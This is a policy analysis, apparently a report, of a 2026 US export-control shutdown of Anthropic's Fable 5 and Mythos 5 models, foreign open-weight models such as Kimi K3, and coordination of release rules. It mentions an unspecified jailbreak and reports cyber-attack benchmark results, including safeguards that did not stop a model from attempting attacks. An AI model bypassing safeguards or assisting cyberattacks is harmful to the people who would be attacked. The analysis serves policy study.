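In a statement on the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. It later reported that every other model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most advanced result in Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

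The two accounts are partly compatible. Amazon's researchers could have found a real jailbreak that, in their tests, gave them nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The important question is whether the method would have unlocked something worse. Anthropic says it would not have, and the government has published no evidence that it would have.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, as quoted by S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. But Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the safeguards used before and after the shutdown and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI's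 work supports the shutdown only if officials thought this model needed even stronger safeguards. They could have defended that view, but they haven't publicly.

*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that one official told Axios the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved 111 organisations to receive an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

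Each of these worries would need a different remedy. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak or remove a partner, but it couldn't strengthen the government's networks. Without knowing which worry had led to the order, the company couldn't be sure what would get the order lifted.

Some observers suspected that Commerce issued the June order out of a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) reports that a federal judge threw out that designation as retaliation on 27 August. The ruling was about the Pentagon and doesn't show that Commerce had the same motive. Commerce could have best answered the suspicion by publishing a technical case for the order.

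### How export law reached the models

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security does this through the Export Administration Regulations. A company normally needs a licence if its product is on a control list or is going to a user or use that the regulations restrict.

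Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817 of the Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence service in certain countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes letters about chip sales to particular Chinese customers. Lutnick's letter instead covered every foreign person in the world, so a user in Canada needed a licence just as one in Russia did.

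Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule covers an engineer on a temporary work visa, but not citizens or lawful permanent residents. This is why Anthropic's own foreign staff lost access. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warned that such controls could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

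The letter works as written only if using a model over the internet also counts as exporting it or releasing its technology, which is the weakest step in the government's legal case.

### Whether using a model is an export

A Fable 5 customer sends a question and receives an answer, but the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of software is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In a 2016 rule, the bureau added that "potential access" to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology.

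The government's best reply is that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, by training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers probably shouldn't count as a controlled release just because they can be used for distillation.

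Under a narrower theory that Rozenshtein suggests, an answer that helped someone build a cyberattack tool might qualify as technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. But Lutnick restricted the whole model, including its answers about cooking. To justify that, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

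Many in Congress seem to have doubted that the existing law covered remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. On 30 June Mayer Brown still described the bill as pending. Even if it became law, it would cover only items already subject to the export regulations, so the department would still have to show that a model was one of them.

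The Biden administration had tried a more conventional control. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list, so developers would have needed a licence to send them to many countries. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office, but Commerce announced the rescission on 13 May 2025, almost four months later and two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded from then on, while Mayer Brown refers only to a policy of not enforcing it. Both descriptions have some basis, because Commerce said in the announcement that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.

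Chris McGuire noted on the ChinaTalk podcast that an administration that wasn't enforcing the earlier controls on models had now introduced its own. It had also chosen a harder legal route, because export law fits a file of weights, which someone can send abroad, much better than it fits a conversation with a chatbot.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the US government over the shutdown on 23 June. The legal technology company claimed "existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), and argued that no statute authorised the order. The export act exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual rules on public notice and court review, so challengers generally have to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Commerce withdrew the controls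 a week after Legion sued, which left a court little reason to decide whether the order was lawful. The department could therefore send a similar letter to another developer without a court having ruled on the first one.

### What changed by 30 June

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think such safeguards are impossible for any current model, so insisting on them would have kept Fable 5 offline indefinitely.

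On 26 June, Lutnick let about a hundred trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes sense if officials cared mainly about who had access, since they could check the listed organisations but not the public.

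Four days later Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, citing the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, says the public regained access to Fable 5 the same day. Anthropic's own notice gives the date access returned as 1 July.

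By then Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique. The company had also offered the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, along with engineers to help test them. It promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide computing power for government research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard.

The underlying model did not change between 12 June and 30 June, and the new classifier dealt with one technique. Most of Anthropic's promises were about future models or future jailbreaks. The negotiations therefore probably changed the company's relationship with the government more than they changed Fable 5. Commerce has not published the evaluation behind its decision, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction in risk came from the classifier, or whether officials had initially overestimated the risk.

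### What the shutdown proved

The US government can stop a hosted model worldwide in less than five hours if the developer is American and obeys. The European Commission's recall power is much slower. Anthropic objected to the US government's letter but obeyed it, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. It also cut off Americans, which the letter did not require, because it had no quick way to exempt them.

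Kessler confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said the law didn't require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they don't have to approve an is-informed letter. The department also held no public hearing before the order and had published no standard that a developer could check its model against.

Kessler's answer is more convincing for section 744.22 than for section 4817, the other power that Lutnick cited. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had written to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires for identifying an emerging technology. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) also asks whether unrestricted models had the same ability, and who would decide when to restore access.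 A letter under section 744.22 needs no interagency review, but that doesn't settle whether the department could skip the process in section 4817.

The shutdown also gave officials more influence over releases that they hadn't formally restricted. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the voluntary process in the June executive order. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 came on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. OpenAI had agreed to the limit, though it had received no publicly known export order.

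### The case for acting first

Some export lawyers defend the speed of the Fable 5 suspension. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that officials who fear a leak should stop it first and settle the technical merits afterwards. This approach suits a hosted model because the developer can restore access later, whereas nobody can take back a dangerous ability once a foreign intelligence service has it.

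This is a good argument for the first few hours but a much weaker one for the following two weeks, when officials had time to explain the danger and compare Fable 5 with other models. The pause harmed security as well as business, since organisations that used Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software also lost access to it.

The strength of the case for speed also depends on what officials are trying to prevent. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards. Officials can ask how much a model adds to what an adversary can already do, which requires them to know what every other available model can do. Or they can restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if others have it too. The second standard is easier to administer and avoids waiting for proof that may come too late, but it could cover nearly every frontier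 model.

The June order is hard to reconcile with either standard. If the ability alone was enough, Commerce should also have considered GPT-5.5, which Anthropic says could do the same thing. If officials thought Fable 5 added something new, they needed evidence from a comparison with other models. They have published none, though they may have classified evidence of this kind.

William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, is pessimistic about both strict and loose controls. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he recalls that strict American controls on products such as night vision equipment and commercial satellites encouraged foreign alternatives, while loose ones let technology leak to adversaries. He also doubts that any technical fix will last. If he is right, officials who restore access to a model after each fix should expect to face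 the same decision when someone finds the next jailbreak.

### Remedies short of a shutdown

Rasser, a former AI executive who works at a national security think tank, wants Congress to create an AI security review agency, with CAISI as its technical core. The agency would match its response to its findings.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Conditions on release, narrower access, more detailed logs |
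| High-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required repairs |
| Acute threat to national security | An emergency order, classified review and referral to other agencies |

For an acute and credible threat, the agency would conduct an emergency review within 72 hours and then issue a temporary order. Independent experts would check the claim, and the agency would have to publish a written finding within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof. An order would lapse if officials missed a deadline, and a court could review the result.

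Seventy-two hours is very little time to evaluate a frontier model. Rasser replies that the agency would only be checking a specific claim against results it already had from testing the model before release. This seems realistic for the June case, because the main dispute was whether weaker models could do the same things, which a prepared team could test in a day or two.

His timetable would have been slower in other ways. If the review had started on the evening of 12 June and taken the full 72 hours, Fable 5 could have stayed online until 15 June. For threats that might cause serious harm within hours, the agency would need the power to pause a model during the review. The written finding could also have come in July, after the actual controls had ended. The main benefit in June would have been a milder remedy. If the agency had agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was narrow, it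 would have required a patch, and most customers would have kept the model.

Officials would still need a way to decide how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone else could find it. In June, the two sides would probably have disagreed most about the first score, but they would at least have known which experiment could settle it. Companies have an interest in giving their own jailbreaks low scores, so a government that used this scale would need testers who could repeat the companies' work.

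The Commerce Department could also be more precise under its existing powers, if courts accept that remote access is an export. Mayer Brown suggests that the department publish the technical features that concern it in a temporary control category, 0Y521, so that every developer would face the same standard. The department showed on 26 June that it could exempt trusted organisations and Anthropic's own staff without lifting the wider restriction. Including those exemptions in the original letter would have kept Mythos 5 available to defenders and let Anthropic's foreign engineers work on the repair from the first night.

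## Reaching foreign developers and freely downloadable models

The Commerce Department was able to take Fable 5 offline in an evening because Anthropic is an American company. About five weeks later, on 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish the model's weights by 27 July. No government outside China could give Moonshot a binding order.

### Where leverage comes from

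A government can pressure a foreign developer by controlling access to customers, giving orders to people and firms in its own territory, or withholding something the developer needs.

A government can use access to its country's customers as leverage over any foreign company that wants to sell there. Orders to the local app stores, cloud companies and download sites that supply a model to users can work even if the developer has no office in the country. A government can also restrict the inputs developers need, the most important of which is advanced chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how the United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022.

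Chip controls are powerful, but they slow everything a developer trains, long before anyone knows what the models will be able to do. They also can't block one finished model while allowing another. Restricting market access is more precise, but it has little effect on a company that gives its model away.

### The European approach

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before placing its model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has written its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-source models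 don't need a representative unless the model presents systemic risk.

The representative gives the Commission a contact, but not necessarily someone it can fine, because the penalties for breaking the model rules fall on the provider. The representative may also be a small consultancy without the provider's money.

A developer that doesn't supply the EU has no duties under these rules, which is a problem when Europeans use its model anyway. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models address one such case. If a developer's terms clearly exclude the EU, and a European company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company counts as the model's provider. The company is then responsible for a model whose training data it never saw, and it can't repeat the tests that the developer should have run during training.

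European privacy regulators have already acted against AI companies based outside Europe. In September 2024, the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, €30.5 million for building a database of people's photographs. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. In January 2025, the Italian regulator asked DeepSeek how it handled Italians' personal data. DeepSeek said it didn't operate in Italy and European law didn't apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But anyone in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model and run it themselves.

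A case under the AI Act against an absent developer would probably end much the same way. The Commission could impose a large fine but collect only from assets it could reach, since courts in other countries rarely enforce a foreign government's penalties. National authorities could act against European products built on the model, but neither step would remove copies people had already downloaded.

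### When European rules spread

The more hopeful theory is that European rules spread abroad without being enforced there. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect. A company that sells worldwide may find it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere than to make two versions of its product. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), she lists five conditions for it. The market must be large, with capable regulators and strict rules. The rules must cover something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, and the product must be hard to split into different versions.

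Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the theory to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), before the EU had settled the text of its AI Act. They expected companies to apply parts of the European rules worldwide and other countries to copy parts into their own laws. The prediction about other countries has partly come true. South Korea's AI Basic Act, for example, requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative, as the EU Act does.

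Whether companies apply European rules worldwide depends on how late in development they can make a separate version for Europe. Training a separate model would be very expensive, so a duty that changes training should affect every customer. A developer also tests a model's dangerous abilities once and protects a single set of weights, so Americans benefit from whatever care the AI Office demands. Safeguards are easier to vary by region, because a company can run an extra classifier only for European users. The launch date is the easiest to vary, because a company can block European users until it is ready to launch there. European rules are therefore much more likely to change how developers test a model than to determine whether the rest of the world gets it.

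A company can also keep the product out of Europe, at least for a while. This makes sense when the expected legal cost of launching is more than a few months of European revenue.

### What Europe has waited for

Several AI products have reached Europe late:

| Product | Launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Questions from the Irish privacy regulator |
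| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Licence excludes developers based in the EU | Uncertainty about EU law, chiefly on personal data |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | EU competition rules for large platforms |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI gave no detailed reason |

These cases show that companies are willing to delay releases in Europe, but they are poor evidence of how the AI Act's duties for frontier models affect releases, because those duties began only in August 2025. The known reasons for the delays concern privacy and competition. The table also leaves out products that arrived on time, such as GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in Europe and the United States on the same day, five days after the duties began.

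Bard is the best example of regulators gaining something from a delay. Google gave users more information and more control over their data before the European launch. Meta's licence for Llama's vision models gave no rights to individuals living in the EU or companies based there, but it let Europeans use other companies' products that contained the models. The restriction was only a term in a contract, so once Meta had published the weights, a European who ignored the licence could get a copy as easily as anyone else.

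Europe's long wait to test Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026 resulted instead from US government restrictions on distributing them abroad. The Brussels effect depends on a company being free to choose between complying with European rules and leaving the market. Anthropic could not sell in Europe without its own government's consent, so the size of the European market was little help.

### Kimi K3

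Moonshot had a commercial reason to give its model away. Krywko reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of the announcement because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let other companies run K3 on their own machines and spread it much further than Moonshot could alone.

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing institutes, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the promised release of the weights. One test was The Last Ones, the simulated company network on which Claude Mythos Preview was tested in April. The other was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into a working attack. The most serious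 result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete break-ins, out of 10 attempts | 1 | None reported | 6 and 7 for the two best |

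K3 was the strongest open-weight model on these tests but well behind the best closed ones. The American models ran with their outer safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would get less help with attacks from them. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

Ten attempts is a small sample, so the one complete break-in is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But if the rate is 10%, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has about a 90% chance of getting through at least once. On a real network, the failed attempts might alert someone.

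The two institutes could warn people, and did, but neither government could have stopped the release even if the result had been worse. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can block a model, even one from its own country. Moonshot didn't need British or American customers to publish the weights, and export licensing for American technology doesn't apply to weights that a Chinese company made.

Washington did have some influence over how easily Americans could get K3. Moonshot posted the weights on Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, and Hugging Face is an American company. The Commerce Department can also ban technology from firms under a foreign adversary's control, as it did in 2024 with Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. But China has its own download sites, and Americans could have downloaded a copy of K3 from one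 of them.

Reports that the administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models divided the industry. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a letter of 22 July in which the Little Tech Association, on behalf of 179 founders and companies, asked for continued access to open models. The association accepted stricter rules for government systems and critical infrastructure if a foreign adversary still controlled or operated the model, but opposed them for an American company running a downloaded copy with no such connection. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued publicly that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

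Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* calls enforcing a ban futile and recommends preparing for powerful models that anyone can download and use without safeguards. The first claim is too sweeping, because a ban would probably stop banks, hospitals and most other American businesses from using K3, since they have lawyers and a lot to lose. But it would do very little to stop criminals or foreign intelligence services, who are the reason to worry about the model's cyber skills.

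Moonshot published the weights under a custom licence that lets others run the model on their own infrastructure, as TechInformed reported. Only China's government could have prevented the release, because it can give orders to a company in Beijing. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that it may want to block a later release, for instance if someone uses a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

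### How much time a refusal buys

Open-weight models put a rough limit on what a country can achieve by refusing to allow a release. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

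If a government refuses to let a model out, people who wanted its abilities have to wait until a producer outside the rule catches up:

delay ≈ the shortest lag among producers that the refusal doesn't bind

Suppose a US approval law had been in force in November 2026 and officials had refused to approve GPT-6.2 Astra. If the refusal had bound only OpenAI, an American rival might have offered a comparable model within weeks. If officials had applied the same standard to every American developer, the next comparable model would have been an open one from abroad, arriving in about March 2027, assuming a four-month lag. The delay would have been longer only if foreign developers had also held back their models.

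The estimate of the lag depends on what one measures and when:

| Source | Ability measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

For a refusal based on cyber capabilities, the cyber figures matter more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the October result, in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the leading open model. On that estimate, an open equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra would arrive in May or June 2027. It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the cyber gap had narrowed, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the general gap had widened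 slightly since October 2025. Both could be right, since they measured different things.

All of these figures are averages or comparisons of a few models, and they describe the past. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Two models with the same overall score can also differ on the one ability that worries a government. K3, for example, failed completely at arbitrary code execution.

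How the tests are run also affects the results. The newsletter Interconnects AI complains that Epoch AI and CAISI use simple, standardised software around each model instead of the tools that developers train their models to work with. AISI didn't try to get the most out of open models, though a determined attacker would, and says it probably underestimated them slightly as a result. By contrast, the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use, and puts it at least four months behind the closed frontier and more likely six.

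A refusal might also lengthen the lag, because other developers can't distil a model that never goes on sale. The White House claimed that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable 5, though Semafor notes that some experts doubt it. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot announced K3. That could have been long enough to improve the last stage of training, but hardly long enough to build a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Distillation from earlier Claude models may also have helped. If much of open models' progress comes from distillation, they would fall further behind frontier models that stayed private.

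The gap of four to seven months is short but useful. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Refusing release to defenders as well as the public would waste most of that time. After the gap, the public could download a similarly capable foreign model with no working safeguards, while the refused model, which has classifiers, remained unreleased. Officials would then have little reason to keep refusing.

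### States without a developer

Most governments will never have to decide whether a domestic company may release a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, write from the perspective of these countries. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and the fifty highest-ranked models all come from them. Other countries mostly use these models over the internet, so a foreign company or its government can cut off their access in a day.

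Building a national frontier model is not a realistic answer for countries that lack one. Training costs keep rising, and a single run may cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Isambard-AI, Britain's main public AI supercomputer, draws about 5 megawatts, while a leading training cluster needs 130 to 180. Heavy spending doesn't guarantee independence either. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, but it still depends on American chips and had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

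Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a cheaper set of protections. A government should arrange for important organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. It should store the weights in its own country, have the computers to run them, and practise switching over. They estimate that the computers would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that training people to operate the models and testing independently would cost tens of millions a year.

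These states therefore want open weights because no foreign government can switch them off, which is also why release regulators fear them. A rule that kept dangerous weights from criminals would also keep them from a small country's cybersecurity agency. Woodward and Rogoyski don't fully resolve this conflict, though they suggest that producing countries maintain access for allied defenders when they cut off the general public.

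Their fallback is at least affordable on a small scale. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, to operate K3. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 costs $3 billion to $5 billion. At that rate, 64 would cost about $2 million to $3 million. A ministry could pay for that, but serving a whole country's hospitals and banks would cost many times more.

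They admit that they generalise from one short episode in June. The controls ended within weeks, and American companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so those companies have a strong reason to resist another shutdown. They reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. Britain's testers lost early access in September, after the paper was written, which supports this argument.

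### Controlling use at home

A government that can't stop a release can still regulate how people on its territory use the model. Ansari rated twenty technical controls that work while a model is running, and found that a single country could use sixteen of them. Seven are strong enough to be the main tools of a national regime, including customer identity checks, output filters, limits on how fast someone can send requests, and an off-switch. Another nine would support these. The remaining four aren't usable yet because no company offers them as a product.

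Cloud companies already add their own controls. Google keeps prompts and answers for 60 days when customers use certain powerful models, including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, through its Vertex AI service, regardless of Anthropic's own retention policy. A government could require something similar of any company that hosts K3. The government wouldn't need Moonshot's cooperation, because the host runs the model.

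The figure of sixteen calls for some caution because Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second person who checked seven of the twenty agreed on five. The evidence comes from four American suppliers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Other governments can write these controls into law, but they would depend on foreign firms to carry them out, and a supplier that dislikes the law can leave the market.

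Ansari also acknowledges that none of the main national tools reaches a foreign provider that doesn't sell in the country, or a hostile state that runs the model on its own computers. Someone who runs open weights at home has no cloud company checking identities or filtering answers. National controls on use will therefore catch careless customers and some criminals, but hardly any well-equipped opponents.

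### A less borderless industry

National rules still have some force over freely downloadable models, because most people can't run the largest ones themselves. K3 is free to download, but few people own 64 accelerators to run it on. The Little Tech Association itself observes in its letter that most users will reach the largest open models through specialised hosting companies, which can verify customers, keep logs and limit requests. A country with many of these companies has real influence over how people use a foreign open-weight model, even though it had no say in the release.

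Moonshot's suspended subscriptions are further evidence of this. The company ran out of computing power within days of a launch, so it depends on whoever can supply more, and American law still restricts much of that supply. The Netherlands and Taiwan have similar influence further up the supply chain, because the Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines that print advanced chips and Taiwan's TSMC dominates the manufacture of those chips.

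But only a handful of governments have this leverage, and using it encourages others to find substitutes. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. European countries built their own system, even though most of them were American allies. A substitute for American AI is already available for free, if users can get the chips to run it.

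## Coordinating release rules between governments

A government that restricts releases by its own developers usually protects the public for only a few months, until a foreign developer offers a similar model. Its developers lose customers, and its people are still harmed if the foreign model is dangerous. Both problems would shrink if the main producing countries applied the same rule, but each would prefer the others to follow it while its own firms keep releasing models.

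### Two countries, two models

Suppose countries A and B each have a developer with a new model, and the models are about equally capable. Each government can require two months of tests that find and fix the worst dangers, or it can let its developer release immediately. If both models come out together, each country earns $10 billion. If one comes out two months earlier, its country earns $14 billion and the other earns $6 billion. An untested model also does an expected $3 billion of damage in each country, because attackers can use it across borders. These figures are invented.

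| Payoffs in billions of dollars | B tests | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A 10, B 10 | A 3, B 11 |
| A releases at once | A 11, B 3 | A 4, B 4 |

If B tests, A gets 11 by releasing at once and only 10 by testing. If B releases at once, A gets 4 by doing the same and 3 by testing. Releasing at once is therefore better for A whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both release at once and get 4, although each would get 10 if both tested.

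The trap depends on how much damage each government expects at home. Being first is worth $4 billion to A, so A skips the tests as long as it expects its own model to do less than $4 billion of damage at home. A government that expected $5 billion of damage would test its models even if nobody else did. Governments therefore disagree partly about facts. If A expects $5 billion of damage and B expects $1 billion, B will release its model untested and A will suffer from it. The most useful thing A can do may be to show B better evidence.

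A promise to test changes nothing if neither country can check on the other. But suppose A finds out in time that B has skipped its tests, and then releases at once too. B gets 4 instead of 11. If q is the chance that A finds out in time, B's expected payoff from cheating is:

4q + 11(1 − q) = 11 − 7q

If q is more than one in seven, this is less than the 10 that B gets by keeping its promise. So the checks can be far from perfect, but they have to work quickly. A's threat is also believable, because once B has released an untested model, A does slightly better by releasing too.

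A long lead can remove the incentive to skip tests. If A is a year ahead, it will be first on the market even after two months of tests, so skipping them gains it nothing and costs it $3 billion. B will be second whether or not it tests, so it has no reason to skip them either. If the best Chinese systems are three to eight months behind the American frontier, as some estimates suggest, the United States could require a two-month review and still be ahead, though by less. Leading American developers are often only weeks apart, so the temptation to skip tests is probably greater among them than between the two countries, but a single national law could address it.

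### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known formal version of this argument. It models several teams racing to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's level of safety.

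The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team is just as happy for its rival to win, while if e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad to it as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses:

safety = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would do better by cutting corners and overtaking it. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.5 with the same lead.

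Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that having more teams, or more enmity between them, can make the race to build AI more dangerous. More surprisingly, information can too, because teams that don't know how they compare are more careful on average than teams that know the race is close. This matters for any agreement between governments, since inspectors who check whether a rival has tested its model may also learn how good the model is.

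A later paper, *To Regulate or Not* (2020) by The Anh Han and colleagues, models a population of developers who copy whichever strategy does well. When someone can win the race soon, developers who ignore safety tend to win it at society's expense. But private and public interests conflict only under some combinations of risk and timing, and in a long race society can benefit from more risk-taking. Robert Trager and colleagues (2022) showed that better safety methods may fail to make a race safer, because competitors can use the improvement to push performance further.

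None of these models proves that real governments are in such a race. They treat a country or a company as a single decision-maker with one goal, and they leave out elections, lawsuits and customers' preference for products that work.

### Four designs for a joint rule

The designs below differ mainly in who makes the final decision. Suppose an American developer has a model that does alarmingly well on a cyberattack test, and American officials want to allow its sale anyway.

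Under mutual recognition, governments accept each other's test results but make their own decisions. The EU and the United States already rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, but each decides for itself which medicines to approve. In the example, British officials would receive the American result without repeating the tests. They could keep the model off the British market if Parliament gave them the power, but they couldn't stop the American launch. Mutual recognition might also have reduced the harm in September, when the UK's testers lost early access to new American models, provided the US government was willing to share its own results.

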